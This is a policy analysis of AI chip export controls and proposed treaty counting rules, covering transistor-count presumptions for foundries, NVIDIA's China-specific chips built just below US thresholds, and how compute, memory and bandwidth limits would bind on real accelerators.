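Most AI chip companies design their chips and pay a foundry, such as TSMC, to manufacture them. The foundry prints the circuits on wafers, then the foundry or a separate packaging company cuts the wafers into dies, mounts the dies and tests the finished chips. Export law made foundries responsible for knowing whether a chip was controlled, but they often had to rely on the customer to tell them its TPP.

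In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI accelerator, although US rules barred Huawei from buying the die. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese customer whose order matched it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives three reasons why a foundry may not notice this in time. The foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's confidential design file. Performance is also hard to work out from a design file. And if another company does the packaging, a customer can order modest dies and have several of them joined into a powerful chip.

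An earlier warning sign for foundries was a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The bureau later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have it built into something larger.

In January 2025, the bureau therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The bureau chose this test because a foundry always knows which process it is using and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. The presumption doesn't apply to companies further along the supply chain, which still classify finished chips by TPP and density.

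A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in three ways:

| Who vouches for the chip | What they must state |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | TPP and performance density, showing that the chip is below the limits |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and countries under US arms embargo, including China | Transistor count of the finished package |
| An approved packaging company | Transistor count of the finished package |

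For the second and third routes, the transistor count must be below 30 billion. Packages without high-bandwidth memory get a higher limit of 35 billion for exports completed in 2027, and 40 billion from 2029.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet, and the first list of approved packagers had 24. "Authorized" designers are companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security has not yet vetted but that are headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, with no parent company in China or another embargoed country. The foundry must report its sales to them every quarter. This status was due to become temporary in April 2026, but the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer must apply for approval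 and stays authorized for only 180 days after applying.

Under a newer rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, foundries and packagers need a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Israeli designers, for instance, can't become authorized, so they need approval. The same rule formally rescinded the national quotas of January 2025.

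The January 2025 text also shows how easy it is to make mistakes in a counting rule. It sets limits for packages without high-bandwidth memory for 2027 and for "2029 or thereafter" but not for 2028, when the limit would apparently fall back to 30 billion transistors. Under one paragraph, foundries must presume that chips *below* 30 billion transistors are controlled, while the explanation at the front of the rule uses the word "exceeding". The licence table exempted the chips that the rule was about. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the table in February 2025 but reprinted the other two errors.

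### How to count transistors

The rule calculates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results for all the dies. As with performance density, the calculation leaves out dies made with older planar processes.

This estimate is usually too high, because no real design is packed as tightly as the process allows. WikiChip's *Transistor Density* lists wiring, performance targets and circuit design style among the reasons density varies between products. By common estimates, TSMC's 5-nanometre process can fit about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the formula gives about 112 billion transistors for an H100, compared with the 80 billion NVIDIA reports.

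A quick check can safely overestimate the transistor count, because a chip that passes on the high figure would also pass on the true one. In close cases, a foundry may instead use design software to estimate the actual count from the design file.

Letting the foundry use the actual transistor count instead of the formula makes the limit looser. On the H100's process, the formula gives 30 billion transistors for a die of about 217 square millimetres. A die of that size with the H100's performance density would have a TPP of about 4,200, which is below 4,800. But if the foundry uses the actual count, a scaled-down H100 with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers it "very unlikely" that a package under the limit is an advanced AI chip. That looks right when the formula is used, but too confident when the actual count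 is used. A treaty would do better to allow only the formula and to settle close cases by testing the finished chip's speed.

Transistor counts would be a poor measure of a cluster, although a treaty could in principle use them because, unlike densities, they add up across chips. The A100 has about 92 points of TPP per billion transistors, the H100 198 and the B300 260, so a limit in transistors would allow more arithmetic with each new product. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than an H100, but only a few percent of the H100's TPP, because most of its transistors serve general computing, graphics and cache. Transistor count should be used only to decide which chips deserve a closer look.

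### At the factory and at the data centre

Inspectors who track chips from fabrication onward, as in the MIRI draft, would face the same problem as the foundry, and the foundry might also be helping its government cheat. The US rule relies on statements by companies that the US government has vetted, but treaty members are unlikely to accept one another's lists of trusted companies, so inspectors would need to check as much as possible themselves.

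| | At the factory | At a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Visible from the production line and wafer samples | Requires a laboratory to cut open a chip |
| Die area | Measurable on any finished wafer | Measurable under the cooler, unless dies are stacked |
| Transistor count | Process × area, once the number of dies per package is known | Requires the process and all the die areas |
| TPP | Requires the designer's figures or a finished chip to test | Model number and specification, or a test |
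| Performance density | Requires TPP from elsewhere | Requires process and die area from elsewhere |

Transistor count is a better measure than performance density for factory inspections. Inspectors can determine it without information from the designer, and because a wafer holds dozens of identical large dies, they can take one to a laboratory with little loss. Performance density is calculated from TPP, so an inspector who can calculate it already has the figure that the treaty needs.

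The packaging stage needs inspectors too, because a die with 25 billion transistors may end up alone in a phone or four to a package in an accelerator. The draft's tracking would have to follow dies until they are packaged. Inspectors can then test a sample and assign the product a permanent TPP. BIS already requires independent testing of a chip's performance for exports to China under the rules it eased in January 2026.

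Neither silicon measure is much use at a data centre, because inspectors would have to take servers apart to measure dies and would learn less than they could from the model number. The November 2026 rule also uses TPP for data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives a company based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million points of TPP. That is about 758 H100s, and the bureau adds together the TPP of linked data centres that share computing work.

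## What chip designers did below US export thresholds

The United States has changed the measures in its chip export controls several times since October 2022. After most of these changes, NVIDIA released a product for China that fell just below the new limit, once by only 0.1%. These redesigned chips are the closest thing treaty drafters have to a field test of a unit, because they show which properties designers give up when a rule counts them and which they keep.

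### October 2022: slower links

The first rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early form of TPP and had at least 600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to other chips, not counting memory. Exporters needed a licence to send such a chip to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. NVIDIA's A100 barely met both limits, with a score of 4,992 and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

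A designer could escape this rule by failing either test, and NVIDIA chose the links. An A100 has 12 NVLink connections of 50 GB/s each, and its Chinese version, the A800, has eight. The H800 likewise kept eight of the H100's 18. The rule counted every link, including PCIe, so the totals were about 464 GB/s for the A800 and 528 for the H800. Both chips kept the full 16-bit and 8-bit speed of the originals. (The H800 lost nearly all of its 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for simulating physics but hardly for AI.)

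The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about eight weeks. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

which is over three times the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban training. The slower links did cost DeepSeek something. Its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for moving data between chips, about 15% of the chip. They would have needed some of those blocks on H100s too, because much of the traffic ran between servers, over a network that NVIDIA had not slowed down.

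If a treaty covers only chips or clusters that exceed both of two limits, an owner can avoid inspection by staying under whichever limit is easier to meet. MIRI's amended definition avoids this problem by covering any cluster that exceeds either its computing limit or its memory limit.

### October 2023: less arithmetic

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect test and set limits on TPP and performance density. Data-centre chips fell into two tiers. The upper tier began at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify the bureau before sending a lower-tier chip to China, and the bureau could still require a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres only had to stay below a TPP of 4,800.

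These rules caught the A800 and H800. NVIDIA answered with three data-centre products and a gaming card:

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Nearest limit | Margin below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.3 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | TPP of 4,800 | 1.9% |

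NVIDIA built all four on dies it already made, and the size of the die determined which limit each chip met first. The H20 uses the H100's die of 814 square millimetres. The density limit of 3.2 would have allowed this die a TPP of 2,605, so the chip met the TPP limit of 2,400 first. The L20's die is smaller and reaches the density limit at a TPP of 1,949. The L2's die is smaller still, and the density limit would have allowed it a TPP of only 941, so NVIDIA instead kept its TPP below 1,600, where the density limit doesn't apply.

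The RTX 4090D is the simplest redesign of the four. It has 456 tensor cores, compared with 512 in the RTX 4090, and the same clock speeds and memory, according to HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*. Scaling the RTX 4090's TPP of 5,285 by 456/512 gives 4,707. The 4090D's density is far above both tiers, but it was exempt from them because it is a gaming card.

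In the next generation, NVIDIA kept all the cores and memory of the RTX 5090 in the RTX 5090D but capped its AI speed, according to Notebookcheck. NVIDIA advertises 2,375 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second for the 5090D, against 3,352 trillion for the 5090. Halving the 5090D's figure and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 4,750, which is 1% under the threshold.

### Why the H20 kept its memory

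The H20 can do only 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but it has more memory (96 GB against 80 GB) and higher memory bandwidth (4.0 TB/s against 3.35 TB/s). Both increases are consistent with adding a sixth stack of the same memory to the H100's five. The links between chips stayed at 900 GB/s. NVIDIA had to cut arithmetic, but the 2023 rule restricted nothing else, so improving the memory was the obvious way to make the chip attractive again.

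The H20 also suited its customers, because generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth. The chip has so little arithmetic that it becomes the bottleneck above only 74 FP8 operations per byte read from memory (296 TFLOP/s divided by 4.0 TB/s). Long conversations with a model like Llama 3 70B need at most about 70 operations per byte, however many users share the chips. The H20 has just about enough arithmetic for that, so it is faster than the H100 at this job by the ratio of their bandwidths, about 19%. In late 2023, before NVIDIA had shipped any H20s, SemiAnalysis estimated an advantage of more than 20% for language-model inference.

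For reinforcement learning, which mixes the two kinds of work, the H20 comes out in between. Suppose that an H100 spends 71% of its time generating, as in the RollPacker measurements, and that everything else slows down in proportion to TPP. The same work on an H20 then takes

0.71/1.19 + 0.29 × 6.7 ≈ 2.5

times as long. One H20 is therefore worth about 0.4 H100s for reinforcement learning, but TPP makes it worth 0.15. With the H200, TPP was off by about a quarter at worst. Here it is off by a factor of more than 2.5, because NVIDIA designed the chip around TPP.

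### Limits on memory

In December 2024 the bureau began restricting exports of memory, starting with HBM stacks sold separately from processors. The controls covered stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The bureau said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. One of the H100's stacks, for example, moves about 670 GB/s and covers roughly 120 square millimetres, which is about 5.6 GB/s per square millimetre. The aim was to keep memory from Chinese accelerator makers such as Huawei. Memory already packaged with a processor did not count as HBM under these controls, so the H20 stayed on sale.

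In April 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers were using that exception to package HBM with a cheap processor, loosely soldered so that buyers in China could remove the memory stacks and use them elsewhere. If the report is right, the product's only purpose was to export memory under the wrong classification.

In the same month, the US government told NVIDIA that the H20 now needed an export licence. NVIDIA told investors that the order also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This restored the interconnect test that the bureau had dropped 18 months earlier, and a chip could no longer avoid the controls by having low arithmetic performance. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge on its inventory, and Notebookcheck reports a further $2.5 billion in lost revenue.

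The US government reversed the ban within months. NVIDIA said in July that officials had promised licences, and it received the first ones in August, after the government had asked for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth in the following quarter.

The bandwidth limits remained after the ban on the H20 ended, and NVIDIA designed a chip to meet them. It replaced HBM with GDDR7, the slower memory used in graphics cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000D (B40) Blackwell GPUs* relayed a Reuters report that mass production of a cheaper successor to the H20 would begin by June 2025. Early accounts disagreed about its memory bandwidth. heise online's *Cat and mouse* gave 1.7 to 1.8 TB/s, similar to the RTX Pro 6000 on which NVIDIA based it. The card that began shipping in September, the RTX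 6000D, had about 1,398 GB/s, just under the export limit of 1.4 TB/s given in Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China*. The early figure may have been a guess based on the parent product, or NVIDIA may have slowed the memory once it knew the limit.

NVIDIA also reduced the memory bandwidth of its gaming card, the RTX 5090D, which at 1,792 GB/s was well over the limit. It replaced the card with the RTX 5090D V2, which Notebookcheck had reported as a rumour under the name RTX 5090DD. The V2 has a memory bus of 384 bits instead of 512, which cuts the bandwidth by a quarter, to 1,344 GB/s, and the memory from 32 GB to 24 GB.

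The export rules did not limit memory capacity, and in 2026 NVIDIA used that freedom too. Its RTX Pro 5500 has as many cores as an RTX 5090 and again has 1,398 GB/s of bandwidth, but it has 84 GB of memory, 2.6 times as much as the RTX 5090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so NVIDIA must also have held the new card's TPP below 4,800, or the card would need a licence.

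US senators tried to write all these measures into law. The Senate attached the GAIN AI Act to its defence bill in October 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final version. The act defined an advanced chip by its TPP and density or by its data rates. A chip would have qualified with 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, or a combined 1,700 GB/s. The combined limit is sensible because, without it, a designer could build a chip with 1,399 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,099 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, a total of almost 2,500 GB/s. Later bills focus on who gets the chips. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) lists proposals to let Congress review export licences and to have the Commerce Department track chips, along with a bill on remote access that the House has passed.

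### The H200 rule and the rented chip

Under the policy BIS adopted in January 2026, a chip can get the easier review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that total DRAM bandwidth is the chip's combined bandwidth to all its DRAM, so splitting the memory among more stacks doesn't help a chip stay under the limit.

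This time the limits came after the products. AMD had released the MI325X more than a year earlier, and its TPP of about 20,900 is less than 1% under the ceiling. Its bandwidth is 6 TB/s. The rule also applies only to chips that were on commercial sale in the United States on 13 January 2026, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) points out. A chip that NVIDIA designs for China after that date therefore can't qualify, however low its TPP.

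That date probably made a difference. In 2025 NVIDIA was reportedly considering a chip called the B30A. 3DTested's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* describes it as half a B300, with one compute die and four memory stacks. Half a B300 has a bandwidth of 4 TB/s and a TPP of 27,000 in FP4, but only 18,000 in FP8 and FP16. NVIDIA could have brought the B30A under both ceilings by slowing its 4-bit arithmetic.

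Critics of the policy measure the H200 by its arithmetic performance. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, calls it six times more powerful than the H20. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP but 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so how much a developer gains by switching depends on whether it uses the chips for training or generation.

Few H200s had reached mainland China by the summer. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside the mainland.

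In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling remote access to chips as well as their export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets a threshold of 12 million points of TPP for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. National Law Review notes that chips already installed can need a new authorization if the data centre starts serving Chinese companies. Data centres that served these companies before the rule have 90 days to get a licence.

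A total like this should be harder to design around than a limit on single chips, but the rule counts only chips in the control categories. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists those categories and notes that they exclude loose HBM. The H20 and L20 also fall outside them under the 2023 thresholds, as NVIDIA designed them to. A data centre could apparently rent any number of H20s to a Chinese company and still have a total of zero.

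### What the chips were worth to Chinese developers

US officials and analysts have disagreed about the redesigned chips from the start, especially the H20. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it NVIDIA's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Two weeks later, twenty security experts and former officials wrote to him that the H20 was not outdated and that its strength in inference would speed up China's most advanced AI work. By the figures above, Lutnick was right about pre-training, where an H20 does about a seventh of the work of an H100, and the experts were right about inference.

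Sales figures give mixed evidence, though they seem more informative than specifications. Demand for the RTX 6000D was weak at launch. According to Reuters' sources, as reported by TrendForce (2025), sample cards were slower than the RTX 5090, which sold on China's grey market for less than half the RTX 6000D's price of about 50,000 yuan. Some leading companies ordered none. Investment banks had expected NVIDIA to make 1.5 to 2 million RTX 6000Ds by the end of that year.

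About a year later, Chinese companies ordered more than 6 million RTX Pro 5500s, which are similar in performance to the earlier card, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a Bloomberg estimate that NVIDIA will deliver about 1% of the orders in the coming months and 700,000 cards by the end of 2027.

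Demand therefore changed completely even though the specifications barely changed. One reason, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nvidia*, is that Chinese companies first held back from the weaker chips because they hoped for looser rules. Another is that Beijing pressed companies in September 2025 not to buy from NVIDIA. Buyers who expect to receive a fraction of what they ask for also have reason to ask for more. The weak sales of 2025 and the orders of 2026 are therefore both poor measures of what the cards can do. The orders do show that large companies will pay for a chip with slow memory and at most 30% of an H100's TPP, which they want mainly for inference.

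NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the controls had cut the company's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. The company also says that Chinese makers of workstation chips have had "unprecedented growth" since 2022. NVIDIA loses money under the controls, so it has a strong reason to stress their drawbacks. Still, blocking sales of the redesigned chips achieves less if Chinese chips replace them. Huawei has gained market share, although Chinese manufacturers still have trouble matching the best American products.

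Chinese developers may have bypassed the redesigned chips for their most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power, and a third of what is usable for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100s. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories used NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle. If so, developers valued full-strength chips enough to go abroad for them, which suggests the redesigned chips were not an adequate substitute. ChinaTalk's estimate is shaky. Its previous one, in April, was more than a third of all China's computing power, and most of the drop seems to come from a new estimation model rather than from any change in the data centres.

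The H800 is the only redesigned chip whose value is hard to dispute. DeepSeek used it to train a leading model within two years of the chip going on sale. NVIDIA could sell it to China only because the 2022 rule did not cover chips with slower links.

### An exporter redesigns, a treaty member chooses

An exporter wants to sell the most useful chip that a limit allows, whereas a treaty member wants to keep useful chips away from inspectors and can begin with chips that already exist. On the day the treaty takes effect, nobody can redesign an H20 already in a rack in Shenzhen, but its owner can decide whether to put it in a declared facility or keep it and hand over something else.

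An owner who wanted to break the rules would keep the chips that do the most work per point of the unit. The products NVIDIA made for China are good candidates, since NVIDIA designed them to do as much as possible with a low score. The table shows how many of each an owner could keep under the MIRI limits, if graphics memory counts as accelerator memory. It uses a TPP of 4,800 for the RTX Pro 5500, the highest it could have.

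| Chip | Computing limit only | Computing and memory limits | Combined bandwidth under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 54 TB/s |
| H20 | 106 | 13 | 52 TB/s |
| RTX 4090D | 53 | 53 | 53 TB/s |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 53 | 53 | 71 TB/s |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 52 | 15 | 21 TB/s |

The H20 is the best argument for MIRI's memory limit. Under the computing limit alone, an owner could have 106 H20s. On the assumptions above, these could reach the draft's post-training cap by reinforcement learning in about 95 days, compared with 250 days for sixteen H100s. The memory limit reduces the number of H20s to 13, which would need over two years.

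The gaming cards can fit just under both of MIRI's limits. Fifty-three RTX 5090D V2s have 1,272 GB of memory and a TPP of 251,750, each within 1% of the limit, and a third more memory bandwidth than sixteen H100s. They lack NVLink, so training a large model on them would be awkward. Nobody designed them with this treaty in mind, and a designer who did could presumably do better.

If a treaty counts a cluster's total TPP, a manufacturer gains nothing from keeping a chip just under a threshold. Under an export rule that allows a TPP of 2,368 but not 2,400, that 32-point difference is worth billions of dollars to NVIDIA. In a cluster total, it changes each chip's contribution by only 32 points. The manufacturer can still raise whatever the total doesn't count, as NVIDIA did with the H20's bandwidth and then with the RTX Pro 5500's capacity.

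That advantage disappears if the treaty first uses the US thresholds to decide which chips to add up. The H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090D would then all count as zero. An owner could keep ten thousand H20s in an undeclared building, although by TPP they amount to about 1,500 H100-equivalents, nearly a hundred times the cluster limit. The threshold for single chips therefore has to be much lower than the American one. Setting it is difficult because the L2, a data-centre card, has a TPP of 1,544, only slightly more than the 1,440 implied by the speed Intel claims for its next laptop processors.

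New chips differ from existing ones because a state can influence their design. NVIDIA had to offer something that customers would prefer to a grey-market gaming card, and it had to publish or at least leak the specifications to sell it. A state that orders chips for its own use can accept a clumsy design that wastes a lot of silicon, and it can ask for a chip that is faster than its published specifications. One possible model is the RTX 5090D, which has its full set of cores but a lower limit on its AI speed. A limit imposed by software can be removed. In 2021 NVIDIA slowed down cryptocurrency mining on its RTX 3060, and soon afterwards it released a test driver that accidentally removed the restriction. Inspectors should therefore score a chip by all the circuits it contains, unless the manufacturer can show that it has permanently disabled some of them.

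The American cut-off date would help with new chips, but not with the H20s and gaming cards that people already own. A treaty could give every model on sale at signing a fixed score, and any later model a cautiously high score until inspectors had tested it. Manufacturers would then gain little from unexpected designs.

A unit that undercounts some chips would also give states a reason to buy those chips early. The Bureau of Industry and Security refused to delay its 2022 rule by six months because Chinese companies could have used the time to stockpile manufacturing equipment and components. Treaty negotiations would take longer than six months, and the negotiating governments would know the proposed unit well before the treaty took effect, so they could buy the undercounted chips in the meantime. The US government can fix its own rules quickly by issuing a new one every year or so, but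 under a treaty it would need every other member's agreement.

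## Writing the counting rule and trying it on real chips

A treaty that limits more than one property of a cluster has to state how the limits combine. If it joins them with "and", a cluster can avoid the rule by staying under just one limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the US executive order of October 2023 required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. A provider could have built a cluster ten times that fast with a 90-gigabit-per-second network and not had to report it. NVIDIA used the same kind of gap to sell the A800 and H800.

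### "And", "or" and a weighted score

Suppose the treaty sets limits on arithmetic throughput, memory and memory bandwidth, each equal to the total for 16 H100s. An H20 has 0.15 times an H100's throughput, 1.20 times its memory and 1.19 times its bandwidth. If the treaty covers only clusters that exceed all three limits, an owner may keep up to 106 H20s (16 / 0.15) without being covered, because throughput is the last limit they would exceed. If exceeding any one limit is enough, the owner may keep only 13 (16 / 1.20), because memory is the first.

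Google's TPU v6e is lopsided the other way, with 0.93 times an H100's arithmetic but only 0.40 times its memory. An "and" rule would let an owner keep 40 of them, which together do as much arithmetic as 37 H100s, while an "or" rule would allow 17.

If the rule joins its limits with "or", no undeclared cluster can have more than 16 H100s' worth of anything the treaty counts, whatever mix of chips the owner picks. However, each extra limit can only add to the harmless hardware covered. A company that answers customers' questions with ten H200s has 1,410 GB of memory and exceeds the memory limit, although it has the arithmetic of only ten H100s.

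The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues defines a covered cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above either of its two limits. A networked cluster is already a set of AI chips, so on a literal reading the tests for whether chips are connected have no effect. A firm with three H100s in each of six cities would have a covered cluster. Deleting "set of AI chips or" would fix this.

A weighted score has softer edges. It adds the properties up, here with both measured in H100s:

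score = w × arithmetic + (1 − w) × bandwidth

The rule uses a fixed weight *w*, so a given amount of extra bandwidth makes up for the same amount of missing arithmetic on every chip and in any quantity. The earlier estimates for reinforcement learning show that this is wrong. If an H100 spends 71% of its time generating text, an H200 is worth about 1.27 H100s and an H20 about 0.39. Matching these values requires a *w* of 0.37 for the H200 and 0.77 for the H20, so no single weight fits both chips even when they do the same job.

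A formula that does fit both chips adds up time instead:

value = 1 / (g / bandwidth + (1 − g) / arithmetic)

Here *g* is the share of its time that an H100 would spend generating. The treaty would have to specify one workload, but the drafters would have to guess *g* for owners whom nobody is monitoring. A limit of 16 allows 106 H20s for pre-training, where *g* is close to zero, 40 when *g* is 0.71, and 18 when *g* is 0.95, which is typical of reinforcement learning with very long answers.

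A weighted sum also lets an owner trade one property for another. With equal weights, a cluster with almost no bandwidth could have the arithmetic of nearly 32 H100s and stay exempt.

### Four rules and six chips

Here are four ways to complete the sentence "A covered chip cluster is a networked cluster of AI chips with...":

- Compute rule: "...a total TPP above 253,184."
- Memory rule: "...a total TPP above 253,184, or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory."
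- Bandwidth rule: "...a total TPP above 253,184, or more than 53.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth."
- List rule: "...more than 16 accelerators of the models named in the annex."

The compute rule is the first version of the MIRI definition and the memory rule is the amended one. The test needs three figures for each chip:

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 3.35 |
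| H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 268 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 128 | 3.2 |
| TPU v6e | 14,688 | 32 | 1.64 |

The H100's score comes from the treaty text, and the H200 has the same score because NVIDIA lists the same arithmetic rates for both. The B300's memory figure is the usable amount given in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. Google Cloud rates the TPU v6e at 918 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,836 trillion 8-bit ones, and either rate gives a TPP of 14,688. Huawei's engineers have published a rate of 752 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second for the Ascend 910C, the Huawei accelerator in the CloudMatrix 384 system.

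An owner could keep this many of each chip outside the declared facilities:

| Chip | Compute rule | Memory rule | Bandwidth rule | List rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 | 13 | 16 if listed, otherwise no limit |
| B300 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Ascend 910C | 21 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| TPU v6e | 17 | 17 | 17 | 16 |

The memory rule binds before the compute rule on any chip with more memory per point of TPP than an H100, which has about 5 GB per thousand points. The H200 has 9 GB, the Ascend 910C has 11 GB and the H20 has 41 GB, so the gap between the two rules is widest for the H20. The memory limit makes no difference to the B300, which is almost exactly level with the H100, or to the TPU, which has about 2 GB.

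Under the memory rule, the choice of number format also doesn't matter for the B300. The limit is four chips whether inspectors use its 16-bit or its 4-bit score, because a fifth would take the cluster past 1,280 GB of memory.

A treaty could combine all three limits, but for these six chips the memory rule is always at least as strict as the bandwidth rule, so adding a bandwidth limit to it would change nothing. The addition would matter for gaming cards, since an owner could keep 53 RTX 5090D V2s under the memory rule but only 39 if a bandwidth limit also applied.

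The list rule works worst for the newest hardware, because a plain count of chips favors whoever buys the most powerful model on the list. Sixteen B300s do as much arithmetic as 55 H100s, measured by TPP. At half of their 4-bit peak, the B300s would reach the draft's post-training cap of 10^23 operations in 11 days, while sixteen H100s would need 73 days.

Most of these chips come in servers of eight, so the practical limits vary in coarser steps than the table suggests. Under the compute rule, an owner may keep two H200 servers or 13 H20 servers. Under the memory rule, an owner may keep only one server of either type. A single B300 server exceeds the limit under every rule except the list, so a university that buys one would have to put it in a declared facility, while a university with two older H100 servers would not.

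The choice of counting rule affects the two countries that would run the treaty differently. Moving from the compute rule to the memory rule cuts the exempt number of H20s, which NVIDIA made for China, by almost nine tenths and the exempt number of Huawei's Ascend chips by half. The exempt numbers of H100s, B300s and Google TPUs stay the same, though the number of H200s falls. Small Chinese owners would therefore have to move more of their hardware than small American ones, and Chinese negotiators would surely notice. The bandwidth rule has the same effect on the H20 but reduces the exempt number of Ascends by less.

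The draft illustrates its definition with several examples, including three H100 servers in one building, a CloudMatrix 384 and a pod of 32 TPU v6e chips. All three exceed the compute limit, and the TPU pod, with 1,024 GB of memory, does not exceed the memory limit. An example that exceeds only the memory limit, such as 14 H20s, would better show inspectors what the amendment added.

### Proxies that stop working

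TPP and gigabytes are proxies for how far a cluster could take somebody towards superintelligence, which nobody can measure directly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a rule misspecified when its proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose. Such a rule can be underinclusive, missing things it should cover, or overinclusive, covering things it shouldn't. Some of both is normal. A speed limit of 55 forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but the police can enforce it far more easily than "drive safely".

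The closest treaty precedent for designing around a counting rule is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which barred states from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would follow an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, so it was never "in orbit" and the treaty did not forbid it. The Soviet Union did not agree to wording that covered such missiles until 1979.

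A 1992 US law on home recording failed because it described one product too exactly. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become dominant and wrote detailed rules for them, but the law's definition left out recordings on computer hard drives. When the MP3 player arrived, a court found that the law didn't apply to it. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011. Its definition of a driverless car covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace that definition.

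Growth in computing power can also make a limit obsolete. In 1991, the United States defined a supercomputer as one that exceeded 195 million theoretical operations per second. By the end of 2000, it had raised the export limit six times, to 85,000 million. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer controlled much, wherever it was set. According to the article, the rule was badly misspecified for almost seven years before the government replaced it.

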